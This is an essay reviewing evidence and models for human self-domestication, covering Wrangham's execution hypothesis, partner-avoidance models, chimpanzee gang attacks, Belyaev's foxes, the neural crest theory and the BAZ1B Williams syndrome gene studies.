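Participants in the third experiment chose leaving least often, but foragers often prefer it to a confrontation. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when people can choose whom to deal with but never form a coalition.

In each round, each of 20 individuals visits one other, and both decide whether to fight over food or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If both fight, the higher-ranking one gets a reward, f, and the other gets nothing. Individuals gradually become more likely to repeat choices that have brought them rewards, including whom to visit.

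When f is small, the group learns a convention that avoids fights, such as always letting the visitor have the food. Once f exceeds 0.4, the top-ranked individual does better by fighting a visitor than by giving way, and becomes a bully. If people meet at random, more bullies appear as f rises. When f reaches about 0.7, the convention breaks down, and the top half of the group always fights while the bottom half always gives way.

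When people could choose whom to visit, most of the group stopped visiting the bullies and kept to the convention at every value of f. A bully could still visit others and take the food, but so could any other visitor. He therefore earned 1 per round, while somebody who welcomed guests earned 1 from visiting and another 0.4 from each guest. Low-ranking individuals ended up richer than high-ranking ones.

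Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated earnings. Bullies lost visitors, grew relatively poorer and fell in rank. They learned to give way to guests, so visitors came back and the former bullies rose until they were strong enough to bully again. Everyone eventually spent about the same amount of time at each rank, so long-run inequality disappeared.

This avoidance resembles the way the Batek moved away from aggressive people, and it has no free-rider problem because each person benefits from staying away from a bully whether or not others do. But a bully in the model can't kill anyone or stop people from dealing with one another. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that bullies are a greater problem where people can't freely change partners. If people change partners only slowly, the same individuals can stay on top for a very long time. Avoidance took away a bully's power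 only when that power depended on what he earned from others. When ranks were fixed, the bullies ended up isolated but as strong as before.

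## The execution hypothesis: whether killing tyrants made humans less aggressive

Killing a bully, unlike merely avoiding him, stops him from having more children. If a hot temper is partly heritable, each such killing makes the next generation very slightly calmer. Darwin had part of this idea in 1871, when he wrote that criminals who die or spend years in prison can't freely pass on their bad qualities, and that "violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end" (quoted in Del Savio and Mameli, 2020, *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*).

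Boehm thought that forager bands had been killing their bullies since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard primatologist who has studied wild chimpanzees in Uganda, built on Boehm's work to develop the execution hypothesis. It seeks to explain human self-domestication, meaning evolution toward tameness without a breeder choosing the parents.

### The premises

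Wrangham's argument has five premises:

1. Humans have a low tendency toward reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered violence in response to a threat or provocation. They have a high tendency toward proactive aggression, which is planned violence for a goal. Chimpanzees are high in both.
2. Language let ordinary men plan the killing of a stronger man at little risk to themselves.
3. The men they killed were disproportionately reactive aggressors.
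4. The tendency toward reactive aggression is partly heritable.
5. The killings went on for some 12,000 generations, or about 300,000 years.

If all five premises are true, and hot-tempered men didn't make up the loss by having more children in other ways, then humans must have become less reactively aggressive. The condition about children matters as much as any of the premises.

### The execution paradox

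It is odd to suggest that generations of killing made humans gentler, since killing is itself aggressive. *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2018) calls this the execution paradox and answers it by distinguishing reactive from proactive aggression. Suppose a man stabs people who laugh at him, which is reactive aggression. Three of his neighbors then use proactive aggression against him by agreeing on a plan and spearing him in his sleep. He has no more children but they do, so over generations reactive aggression declines and proactive aggression doesn't.

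The execution hypothesis works only if evolution can change reactive and proactive aggression separately. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both kinds use the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression.

Researchers who work with violent people are less sure that the two kinds of aggression can be separated so sharply. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both and that some researchers dispute the strict division. *Maladaptive Aggression* describes them as partly overlapping, though with different physiology and neural circuits. But Wrangham doesn't need a strict division. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* treats the two as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on one and low on the other, and cites research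 linking them to distinct genetic factors.

Even if the genetic overlap were only partial, proactive aggression would fall along with reactive aggression. If the two were equally heritable and had a genetic correlation of 0.5, a fall of one standard deviation in reactive aggression would lower proactive aggression by half a standard deviation. Something else, such as success in war or in plotting, would then have to raise it again.

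The evidence that humans are calmer than apes is fairly strong. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reports that fights within groups are 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. But the execution hypothesis requires humans to be calmer than their own ancestors, whose behavior nobody can observe. Injuries to fossil skulls don't help much, because about 5% of both Neanderthals and early members of our own species had them, and injuries from a hunting accident can look like injuries from a fight.

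The sanctions themselves may also explain much of the low rate of fighting. A Hadza man who could be shot with an arrow in his sleep has reason to control his temper, whatever his genes. To answer this objection, Wrangham has to rely on anatomy and genetics, where he sees parallels between humans and domestic animals.

### Chimpanzee gang attacks

Chimpanzees also kill members of their own communities. Boehm collected 13 cases of severe gang attacks on adult males and concluded that chimpanzees, like humans, single out bullies. If he was right, the execution hypothesis has a problem, because such killings have not made chimpanzees less domineering. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, reexamined the cases and disagreed with Boehm.

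One victim was Pimu, an alpha male at Mahale in Tanzania. He was grooming with a rival, Primus, when for no obvious reason he bit Primus on the hand. Primus bit him in the face, and they fought. Nine minutes later Primus had left and Pimu was wounded. Four other males then arrived, apparently drawn by the noise, and attacked Pimu on and off for more than two hours, although two males partly defended him. Nobody seems to have planned the fight or the attack. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, replaced him as alpha.

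Wrangham compared such attacks with chimpanzee raids on neighboring communities, and with killings by foragers:

| | Chimpanzees attacking one of their own | Chimpanzees raiding neighbors | Foragers executing one of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Often with the victim joining his attackers, sometimes minutes beforehand | Attackers stalk the victim and strike at once | People agree on a victim, often ambushing him later |
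| Attackers | Five or fewer in over half the cases | Six or more in nine of ten killings of adult males | One chosen man, or the whole group |
| Danger to attackers | Injuries in three cases | Very low | Usually low, according to Wrangham |
| Effect on rank | The leader of the attack becomes or remains alpha | No known effect | Nobody takes over the victim's position |

If chimpanzees were targeting bullies, alphas should have been the usual victims, since the alpha is always the worst bully. By Wrangham's count, alphas were attackers six times and victims three times, though elsewhere in the same article he says the alpha won seven fights out of ten. On either count, the attacks mostly helped males who were alphas or wanted to be.

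These cases are few, and the evidence for some is weak. Observers saw only the aftermath of three, and one of the deaths may not have been caused by chimpanzees. A few more killings like Pimu's would change the count considerably. Wrangham's point about planning is more secure because it doesn't depend on how often the alpha loses.

### Targeted conspiratorial killing

Wrangham calls the human method targeted conspiratorial killing. The conspirators choose a victim, make a plan and kill him when he can't effectively fight back. As far as Wrangham knows, no other vertebrate does this. A chimpanzee that wants the alpha dead can't tell another chimpanzee, find out whether he agrees, or arrange to meet somewhere for the attack. Chimpanzees can raid their neighbors without such talk because any stranger is a target and all their companions are allies.

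Planned killings are not always as safe as Wrangham claims, as the casualties in the ambush of /Twi show. Even so, a group that can choose when to attack will usually do better than one that has to fight whenever the bully loses his temper.

The timing of language is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, cite two linguists who argue that until about 200,000 years ago people spoke in crude compounds of at most two words. Such speech would hardly be enough to plan a killing together, yet by Wrangham's dates the killings had been going on for 100,000 years by then. The linguists think that tameness and language developed together, each promoting the other.

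Wrangham accepts that there was such a feedback loop but believes that language came first. He concedes that nobody has explained why this would have happened in our own lineage and not among the Neanderthals, who show no anatomical signs of tameness. Kimbrough and colleagues propose instead that elders killed the babies of violent men, partly because plotting against a baby takes so little language. Of all the premises, the one about language has the least evidence, because speech leaves no fossils. Weapons can't easily replace language in the explanation, since people had good spears by 400,000 years ago and other human species had them too.

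The free-rider problem arises here too. In *Group selection in every way except using the words*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson points out that within a band, people who leave the killing to others do better than the killers. He argues that even if the killers lost nothing by killing, they would only do as well as the others. He concludes that Wrangham is relying on group selection while denying that he needs it. In group selection, traits spread because groups that have them outgrow groups that don't.

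Wrangham assumes that subordinates always gain from killing a selfish alpha if they can do it at little risk to themselves. He admits that nobody has formally modeled when this is true, and that in theory an alpha might be worth keeping if he does enough for the group. Wilson seems right that each killer does the others a favor, but his objection concerns how a willingness to kill evolved, and the effect on aggression doesn't depend on that. If men killed bullies for any reason, including custom or revenge, the bullies still left fewer children.

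### How much killing it would take

Konner, an anthropologist who lived with the !Kung for two years, reviewed Wrangham's book *The Goodness Paradox* in *A Bold New Theory Proposes That Humans Tamed Themselves* (2019). He objected that such killings are rare, and thought women's choice of gentler husbands would have reduced aggression more steadily. Wrangham wrote that it would be valuable to calculate how many executions the theory needs. Here is a rough version of that calculation.

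Suppose that men's reactive aggression follows a bell curve, and that in every generation the most aggressive 1% die childless. Those men average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. (About two-thirds of men fall within one standard deviation of it.)

1. Without them, the average of the remaining men is lower by about 0.027 standard deviations.
2. No women die, so the average for all parents falls by half as much, or about 0.0135.
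3. Suppose heritability is 0.4, meaning that children inherit 40% of any such shift in their parents. The children's average is then lower by about 0.0054.

At that pace, mean aggression falls by one standard deviation in about 185 generations, or about 4,600 years. The average man would then be less aggressive than 84% of the men at the start. Wrangham's argument covers 12,000 generations, about 65 times as long.

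The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The killers always identify the most aggressive men, and kill them before they have children.
- The same genes affect temper in both sexes.
- Heritability stays at 0.4, which requires new mutations to replace the genetic variation that the killings remove.
- Temper has no other effect on how many children a man has.

The heritability of 0.4 is an assumption, since nobody can measure it in a Pleistocene band. But the result doesn't depend on that figure. With a heritability of 0.1, the same change would take about 740 generations.

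A rate of 1% is also plausible. Lee recorded four Ju/'hoan executions between 1920 and 1955, in a population of about 1,500. If 450 were adult men, and men lived another 40 years on average after reaching adulthood, then about 400 men died in that period, and executions account for 1% of those deaths. However, only /Twi was clearly a tyrant, and counting him alone lowers the rate to one in 400, or 0.25%. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take about 640 generations if the man executed was always the most aggressive of the 400.

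Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killings within the band were about as rare. According to the fieldwork that Kimbrough and colleagues cite, 87 males aged 15 to 54 died over 80 years in the forest. Only one of them, a teenager, was killed by someone in his own band, and nothing suggests that he was a bully.

Konner's objection is therefore weaker than it looks, because even rare killings could be enough to make humans less aggressive. If anything, the calculation overstates the effect, since at a constant pace average aggression would fall by about 65 standard deviations over 12,000 generations, which is absurd.

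Selection against aggression might slow partly because people probably kill a man for what he does, regardless of how aggressive he is compared with other men. If the level of aggression that got a man killed stayed fixed while average aggression fell by one standard deviation, the share of men who reached that level would drop from one in 100 to about one in 2,300. Selection would then nearly stop, unless people tolerated less aggression as they became less aggressive themselves.

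None of this shows that the killings took place. Del Savio and Mameli quote Wrangham as saying that past rates of execution are impossible to quantify. Wrangham gets his starting date from fossils with shorter faces and smaller teeth, so those fossils can't also be independent evidence that executions caused the change. His best evidence for the practice is that ethnographers have recorded executions among hunter-gatherers on every continent where such groups lived.

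### Who died, and whether dominance paid

Since rare killings could be enough, whom people killed matters more than how often. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* identifies antisocial men with a history of selfish aggression as the most likely targets among nomadic foragers, but it relies on Boehm for this, so it is not independent evidence. The reports that Boehm and others collected also include killings of supposed witches, adulterers and habitual liars.

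If such mixed motives meant that the victims averaged only one standard deviation above the mean in reactive aggression, instead of 2.67, the same change would take about 500 generations. If they had also had half their children before they died, it would take about 1,000. Wrangham's hypothesis could still hold in both cases. It would fail if the victims were no more hot-tempered than average, because then killing them would not have made humans less aggressive, however many died.

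Some of the tyrants in the reports don't sound especially hot-tempered. The Netsilik shaman who demanded two girls for his guardian spirit was calculating, and the man in the Inuit outcast colony who took two other men's wives probably was too. Killing men like these would also select against planned aggression, which Wrangham says humans kept. He grants that his answer to the paradox works only to the extent that the victims were reactive aggressors.

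Aggressive men who were not killed may also have had more children than other men. In the calculation above, the entire effect disappears if each extra standard deviation of aggression brings a man 2.7% more children. No ethnographer could reliably detect so small an advantage.

Dominance brings a large reproductive advantage among the great apes, where alpha males father more than their share of the young. Wrangham uses this against rival explanations of human tameness. He argues that a despot whom nobody wants as a partner can still take other people's food and force himself on women, much as a male lion feeds on what the females kill.

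This is a problem for Wrangham too. Suppose an ancestral alpha who survived had three times as many children as other men. To make bullying a losing strategy, the others would have to kill more than two-thirds of would-be alphas before they had any children. Occasional executions can make a species less aggressive only if bullies already have few extra children.

There is some reason to think it had, at least among recent foragers. According to the same fieldwork, the two Ache men with the most surviving children were hard-working and peaceful, although two men are too few to generalize from. Alger (2020), in *On the evolution of male competitiveness*, shows in a mathematical model that natural selection can favor highly competitive men if three conditions hold: children need little or no food from their fathers, competing doesn't use up too many productive resources, and the men are not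 closely related. Forager men generally spend much of their time hunting, so the first condition probably fails in many bands.

Ihara also worked out when the strongest of three individuals would end up with the lowest payoff, so that selection would favor weaker or milder ones. This can happen only if the winners of a fight divide the prize by strength and two allies are stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. If the loss from a defeat is a fifth of the prize, the allies have to be more than 1.6 times as strong as that sum. The required bonus shrinks as the loss gets smaller and disappears when there is no loss. Good coordination would help allies meet this condition, which fits Wrangham's account, but the model covers only open fights, not planned killings.

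Much of the disadvantage of bullying may have come from milder sanctions. A man who can't get meat, followers or a wife is likely to have fewer children even if he dies of old age. Boehm thought such sanctions had affected human evolution too, and Del Savio and Mameli question Wrangham's heavy emphasis on executions. Wrangham replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has shown that shunning a man works without the threat of death behind it. He adds that killing a bully can be safer than punishing him, because a dead man can't retaliate.

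He is probably right about the most dangerous men, such as /Twi. But the Ju/'hoansi whom Wiessner studied expelled a troublesome family without threatening to kill anyone. The hypothesis is more believable if executions dealt with the few men whom nothing else could stop, while sharing and ridicule kept everyone else from gaining by bullying.

### Conscience as protection

In *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, Wrangham (2021) argues that subordinate men learned to conspire and got rid of the alphas between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago. In the second stage of his account, they used the same power to enforce other rules, since an alliance that could kill the strongest man in the band could kill anyone. People who readily felt guilt or shame were less likely to break those rules and more likely to convince others that they were sorry, so they lived longer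 and had more children.

Biologists have long struggled to explain why people make sacrifices for non-relatives. On this account the sacrifice is a form of insurance, which Wrangham compares to "a self-imposed tax". Suppose selfish behavior would give a man 2% more children but carries a 3% risk that his neighbors will kill him before he has any. On average he has about 1% fewer children than an unselfish man.

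Wrangham is trying to explain the sense of fairness, duty and obligation. He doesn't think executions are needed to explain sympathy, which other animals also show. As evidence, he points to three quirks of moral judgment. People would rather let harm happen than cause it, would rather cause it as a side effect than as a means to an end, and avoid touching the person they harm. All three make it easier to deny wrongdoing. His explanation is ingenious, but psychologists knew about these quirks before he proposed it, so they are weak support for his theory over others.

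The biologist Richard Alexander proposed an older theory, that morality helped groups cooperate in war. Wrangham objects that chimpanzees die in conflicts between groups about as often as hunter-gatherers do, but have no such morality. The two theories still agree on a good deal. Alexander thought conscience was a way to work out how morally one needs to behave in a given situation, and Wrangham likewise expects people to follow a rule unless they are confident they can get away with breaking it.

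The Hadza token game only partly fits this, because some players were generous even in private, where generosity couldn't protect their reputations. Wrangham could answer that evolved feelings persist when the danger is absent, and that a person can feel guilty without consciously fearing anyone. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both selfish and generous choices in private are then consistent with it.

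Boehm suggested that moral outrage made human groups better at killing. Wrangham notes that outrage can't have started the process if the killings produced morality. He favors language as the starting point.

The calculation about temper is harder to apply to conscience. If 1% of men were executed for bullying, adultery, lying or supposed witchcraft, each offense accounted for only part of that 1%. Everyday punishment of the kind Wiessner recorded was far more common, and a person who kept losing help and goodwill could also have ended up with fewer surviving children. If punishment shaped conscience, these small losses may well have mattered more than the fear of execution.

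### Rule by allied men

In Wrangham's account, the men who killed the alpha became the new rulers. They held the power of life and death over everyone and used it to advance their own interests. Some of their rules, such as the one against murder, were good for the whole band. Others mainly benefited the rulers, such as the rules that women should submit to men and young men should obey their elders. Wilson quotes Wrangham's book as calling such a group "a tyranny of cousins".

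Wrangham doubts that women gained much when allied men replaced the alpha male. An alpha male directs most of his aggression at rival males. Gorilla males weigh about twice as much as females and dominate them completely, but are seldom very violent toward them. Women might have been no better off under ten allied men than under an alpha of that kind.

The alliance may not have been all male. Del Savio and Mameli cite the anthropologist Chris Knight, who thinks that women acting together, partly by refusing sex, also helped to reduce male aggression. Wrangham replies that there is no consistent evidence of forager women using coalitions to control violent men. Among the Ju/'hoansi, however, women started every complaint about meat sharing that Wiessner recorded, and they joined in stabbing /Twi's body. Men seem to have done nearly all the killing, but women may have helped decide who should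 be killed.

Kimbrough and colleagues raise a different worry. If a lone tyrant couldn't hold a band, a few violent "brothers" might, by watching each other's backs. Under the square law, a man of strength 9 facing nine men of strength 3 has about a 4% chance of winning. Now suppose that the same ten-man band contains several such brothers:

| Brothers of strength 9 | Other men of strength 3 | Brothers' chance of winning |
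|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4% |
| 2 | 8 | 16% |
| 3 | 7 | 36% |
| 4 | 6 | 57% |

Few bands would have contained four brothers who were each three times as strong as everyone else. But such brothers, like other humans, would also be good at planned violence. Language would help them conspire as much as it helped the rest of the band, and they could ambush their opponents one by one.

The others could also ambush the brothers, leave, or turn one brother against the rest, as bands did when they asked a man's own kin to kill him. Killing alphas protects people much better from a single strong man than from a strong faction. A man in the ruling alliance has to worry that his allies may turn on him, but nobody is above the alliance as a whole, and people outside it can restrain it only by forming a bigger one or moving away.

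## Whether human skulls and genes show domestication

The anatomical case for self-domestication starts from the shorter faces and smaller teeth of modern humans. Biologists have reported similar differences between domestic animals and their wild relatives. If breeding for tameness shortens an animal's face as a side effect, a short face in a human fossil may be a sign of a milder temper. That inference works only if breeding for tameness does shorten animals' faces and nothing else shortened human faces.

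### The domestication syndrome

In 1868 Darwin noted that domestic mammals share a number of features their wild ancestors lack. Biologists now call these the domestication syndrome. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, list the main ones:

- docility, and juvenile behavior that lasts longer
- white or brown patches in the coat
- floppy ears, or smaller ones
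- shorter muzzles and smaller teeth
- smaller brains
- curly tails
- more frequent breeding cycles

A farmer has good reason to want a calm pig but gains nothing from its floppy ears, which is why the combination is puzzling.

The anthropologist Franz Boas was the first to call humans "self-domesticated", according to Wrangham. Many biologists dismissed the idea because nobody could say what would count as evidence for it or what could have caused it. It also seemed to apply to only one species.

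### Belyaev's foxes

The syndrome is well known largely because of an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His team reached into each cage and bred the foxes that showed the least fear. Within about ten generations they had foxes that craved human attention. Some also had white patches, floppy ears or turned-up tails, although Belyaev had selected only for behavior.

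Part of the change was that fear developed later. Wilkins and colleagues report that unselected fox kits become fearful of strange animals at about six weeks, but kits from the tame line did so only at three or four months. The tame kits therefore had longer to get used to people.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes in Belyaev's experiment to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. Belyaev is usually said to have started with wild foxes and turned them into something like dogs. In 1928 a fur promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding a fox in his arms. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and another old photograph shows an adult Canadian fox with white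 patches and one floppy ear. Mitochondrial DNA from all 24 foxes sampled from the experiment matched Canadian lineages.

So Belyaev's selection can't have created these traits, but it could still have made them more common. Lord and colleagues give these frequencies for the two Russian populations:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
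| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White patches and curled tails were far more common in the tame line. Lord and colleagues reply that both populations descend from so few animals that a trait could have spread in one population by chance. Foxes also raise their tails when they are excited, so the curled tails may reflect mood rather than anatomy. Floppy ears, probably the most famous of the traits, were very rare in both populations.

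If tameness and white patches have a common cause, the tamest foxes within the tame line should be the most likely to have patches. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether they are.

Fox skulls mostly support them. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a bigger difference between wild and farm foxes than between tame and unselected farm foxes, so most of the change in the skull had happened before 1959. But the unselected foxes seemed to fall between the wild and the tame ones, so breeding for tameness may have pushed the skull a little further in the same direction. The samples were too small to settle this.

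A better experiment would start with wild animals. *The domestication of the larynx* cites an experiment in which selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry. Lord and colleagues answer that those rats came from a population already living close to people. White spots and tameness were also not inherited together in the tame rats. Belyaev tried river otters unused to humans, but gave up because few bred in captivity.

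### The neural crest theory

Neural crest cells are stem cells that form along the upper edge of the neural tube, the part of an early embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. They migrate through the body and turn into pigment cells, tooth-forming cells, much of the face, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which helps produce the body's reaction to a threat.

Wilkins and colleagues proposed that these cells link the traits of the syndrome:

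1. People breed from their calmest animals.
2. Many of these animals are calm because they carry gene variants that slightly reduce the supply of neural crest cells. Their adrenal glands are less active, so they react less strongly to threats.
3. The same shortage leaves fewer cells for the coat, jaws, teeth and ears.

White patches fit the theory well because they tend to appear on the paws, the belly and the tip of the tail, which migrating cells have to travel a long way to reach. Wilkins and colleagues admit that they have no direct explanation for curly tails. They also suggest testing the theory by transplanting neural crest cells from domestic chickens into embryos of junglefowl, their wild relatives. If the cells developed entirely normally, the theory would be wrong.

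Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, object that traits can change together without sharing a cause. In one set of chicken crosses, several domestication traits seemed to map to the same places in the genome. After researchers bred the birds for more generations, which shuffled the DNA more finely, they found that each place held separate genes lying close together. A breeder who selects for one such gene will often get its neighbor too, even if the two do different things.

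Genome scans have found signs of selection on neural crest genes in several domestic animals, but those genes also have other functions. SOX2, which stands out in domestic rabbits, also keeps embryonic stem cells from specializing and helps build the brain, so selection on it may have had nothing to do with the neural crest.

If a shortage of neural crest cells causes both pale patches and calmness, dogs with pale patches should tend to be calmer. But *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol. This isn't decisive, because neural crest cells only indirectly affect the outer part of the adrenal glands, where cortisol is made.

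### How consistent the syndrome is

The theory would have less to explain if the syndrome were mostly an illusion. Lord and colleagues compared ten published descriptions of it and found no trait that appeared in all ten. They then compared seven domestic species with their wild relatives, leaving out traits known only from modern breeds because these are poor evidence of what the first domesticated animals looked like. They could confirm only in cats and dogs that white patches and varied coat colors were both more common than in the wild. The skulls of domestic cats are indistinguishable from those of African wildcats, even though domestic cats are supposed to have shorter muzzles.

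Defenders think this standard is too strict. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, argue that it excludes features that nearly all domestic animals share. They would define the syndrome by what has changed, whatever the cause, and point to changes in behavior, body size, brain size and color. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that many of the brain comparisons used the wrong wild animal. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas.

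Johnsson and colleagues take a middle position, accepting a small core of shared changes but excluding face shape, floppy ears and tails. Skulls have changed in many domestic species, but not in the same way. This position doesn't help Wrangham much, because his case for domestication in humans relies most on the face.

Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that the syndrome exists. They argue that it arises because life with humans disrupts the way animals breed in the wild, including how males compete and how females choose mates. If so, a shorter face might show that males had stopped fighting over mates, whether or not anyone had selected for tameness.

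### Changes in the human face

Shorter faces and smaller teeth begin to appear about 300,000 years ago. Modern humans also have smaller brow ridges than their archaic relatives and a face that sits further back, which *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* counts as support for self-domestication. Kimbrough and colleagues add lighter bodies, smaller differences between the sexes and reduced cranial capacity.

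Humans don't normally have floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, so the comparison rests on the other traits of domesticated animals. Whether human brain size fits the pattern depends on when the comparison begins, because skulls grew larger for most of the history of our genus and shrank only in later *Homo sapiens*.

Humans could have domesticated themselves even if the neural crest theory fails, because hormones might link temperament and face shape more directly. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, describes a proposal by Cieri and colleagues that less aggressive humans produced less testosterone and related hormones, which gave them more feminine skulls. This would explain the smaller brow ridges and the smaller difference between the sexes, and it doesn't require humans to resemble domesticated pigs or foxes.

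A single event can't easily explain the timing. Early modern skulls from sites such as Omo in Ethiopia and Qafzeh in Israel are much more heavily built than recent ones, and McCall notes that some of the reduction seems to have sped up from the end of the Pleistocene. He argues that the origin of language can't explain changes that came so much later. He is right that it can't explain them alone, but executions could have kept having an effect long after they began, and the later changes may have had a different cause.

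Food is one possible explanation. Tools and cooking reduced the need to chew, so large jaws may have become a waste of energy. Another is genetic drift, in which a trait changes by chance because some people happen to have more children than others.

In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested whether steady selection had made the face smaller. They arranged 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones in a sequence from early *Homo* to living people, with a separate sequence for Neanderthals. They compared six models of evolution, dividing a total weight of 1 among them according to how well each fit, with a penalty for complexity. For the main change in face shape leading to *Homo sapiens*, stasis (a trait varying around a stable average) got 0.57, random drift got 0.39, and steady selection in one direction got 0.04.

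This counts against the idea that faces shrank under constant pressure for over two million years, but Wrangham never claimed that. He thinks selection against aggression became strong only in the last 300,000 years or so, a period represented by just three of the six groups in the human sequence. In the models, one process operates along the entire sequence. Hubbe and Harvati say they can't rule out selection in a small part of the lineage. They also found a marked change in face shape between Upper Paleolithic and recent people, which fits McCall's point about timing. Their result mainly shows that a shrinking face doesn't by itself prove selection for anything.

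### BAZ1B and Williams syndrome

The best-known genetic evidence comes from Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which people lack one copy of a stretch of 28 genes on chromosome 7. They tend to be unusually friendly and have distinctive faces. People with an extra copy of the stretch differ in the opposite direction, in both face and sociability. One of the 28 genes, BAZ1B, helps control the activity of other genes, and earlier experiments in frogs and mice had linked it to the neural crest.

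Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, studied what BAZ1B does in human cells:

1. They grew neural crest stem cells from four people with Williams syndrome, three with the extra copy and four without either condition. They also used cells from an unusual Williams patient who still had both copies of BAZ1B.
2. They reduced the activity of BAZ1B by about 40% in some cells and 70% in others.
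3. They left a gap in a layer of cells and timed how quickly the cells moved in to close it.
4. They measured which other genes became more or less active, and found 448 whose activity rose or fell with that of BAZ1B.
5. They compared the affected genes with lists of genetic differences between modern humans and two archaic groups, the Neanderthals and Denisovans.

In the gap test, reducing BAZ1B slowed the cells from people with the extra copy but sped up those from people with Williams syndrome. In another test, neural crest cells formed more slowly with less BAZ1B, and more cells died. BAZ1B clearly affects these cells, but reducing it doesn't always slow their migration.

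Compared with archaic humans, modern humans have an excess of new, nearly universal changes in the DNA that controls when and how strongly certain genes are active. These genes overlapped more than chance would predict with those that depend on BAZ1B. Zanella and colleagues called their work "the first empirical validation of the human self-domestication hypothesis".

That goes too far. They showed that a network of genes affecting the neural crest has changed since our lineage split from the archaic ones, but not that the modern versions reduce the supply of neural crest cells, as the theory requires. Testing that would mean putting the archaic versions into cells and comparing them with the modern ones. They also didn't measure anyone's temperament. The friendliness in Williams syndrome may come from a different gene in the same stretch of DNA, since they note that variants of GTF2I and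 related genes underlie unusual sociability in dogs and foxes.

Johnsson and colleagues also warn that such overlaps can easily arise by chance in genome scans, because there are many ways to draw up the lists and developmental genes have many functions. They were writing about scans of domestic animals, but the warning seems just as relevant here. The study makes a genetic link between the human face and the neural crest more believable, but it provides only weak evidence about aggression and none about executions.

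### Rival causes of tameness

Even perfect evidence of self-domestication wouldn't show what caused it. Anything that led calm people to have more children than hot-tempered ones for long enough could have changed skulls and genes in the same way.

#### Bonobos and female choice

Bonobos are the best illustration. They live south of the Congo River and are much milder than chimpanzees, which live to the north. As McCall recounts, Brian Hare and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the ancestors of bonobos became isolated in a region with larger and richer patches of food and no gorillas to compete with. In this account, females could then form lasting coalitions and resist aggressive males, so bullies began to leave fewer offspring than males who got along with females. Bonobos ended up with smaller brains and more juvenile-looking skulls than chimpanzees.

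If this is right, bonobos became tamer without language or planned killing. Tameness alone would then be poor evidence of past executions, though humans may still have become tamer through them. The proposal assumes that the ancestor behaved more like a chimpanzee than a bonobo, which nobody can observe.

Other researchers share Konner's view that women's choice of partners made men less aggressive. Gleeson and Kushnick found that the difference in body size between men and women in hunter-gatherer societies varies with how freely women can choose partners. Wrangham objects that an unwanted despot can still use force, and he raises the same objection to explanations based on self-control and on people's choice of cooperative partners.

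Family records could help separate the effects of female choice from those of execution. Researchers could leave out every man whose neighbors killed him and compare the rest. If execution was the main reason hot-tempered men had fewer children, the remaining hot-tempered men should have about as many as other men. If women's choices mattered more, those men should still have fewer, especially in societies where women choose their own husbands.

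#### Friendliness

Hare later argued that selection in late human evolution favored friendliness within the group over aggression. His view overlaps with Wrangham's, but in his account friendliness is an advantage in itself, whereas the executions in Wrangham's account only remove people whom others find intolerable. A sullen man who never threatens anyone is unlikely to be executed, but he may struggle to find partners and helpers. It would support Hare if such men, and equally unfriendly women, had fewer children than sociable people, and it would support Wrangham if only violent or domineering men did, mainly because others killed them.

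#### Self-control

In *Human Social Evolution* (2020), Shilton, Breski and colleagues reject the comparison with domestic animals. They think human social evolution looks more like that of other social mammals, and that selection favored emotional control, which people develop by dealing with others. On this view, a man who hears an insult may get as angry as his distant ancestors would have, but he is better at holding back.

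Breeding for tameness seems to have worked differently in Belyaev's foxes, since the unselected animals had higher levels of stress hormones. Researchers could therefore look at whether a provoked person has only a mild bodily reaction or a strong one that the brain restrains. The drunken violence around Tsumkwe hints at a strong reaction under restraint, because alcohol weakens restraint, though rapid social change also contributed to the violence.

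But strong self-control would count against domestication more than against the execution hypothesis, because executions could have favored men who hid their fury as well as men who felt none. Dates would be a better test of the execution hypothesis. If people controlled their emotions well long before they had enough language to plan a killing, something other than planned executions must have started the change.

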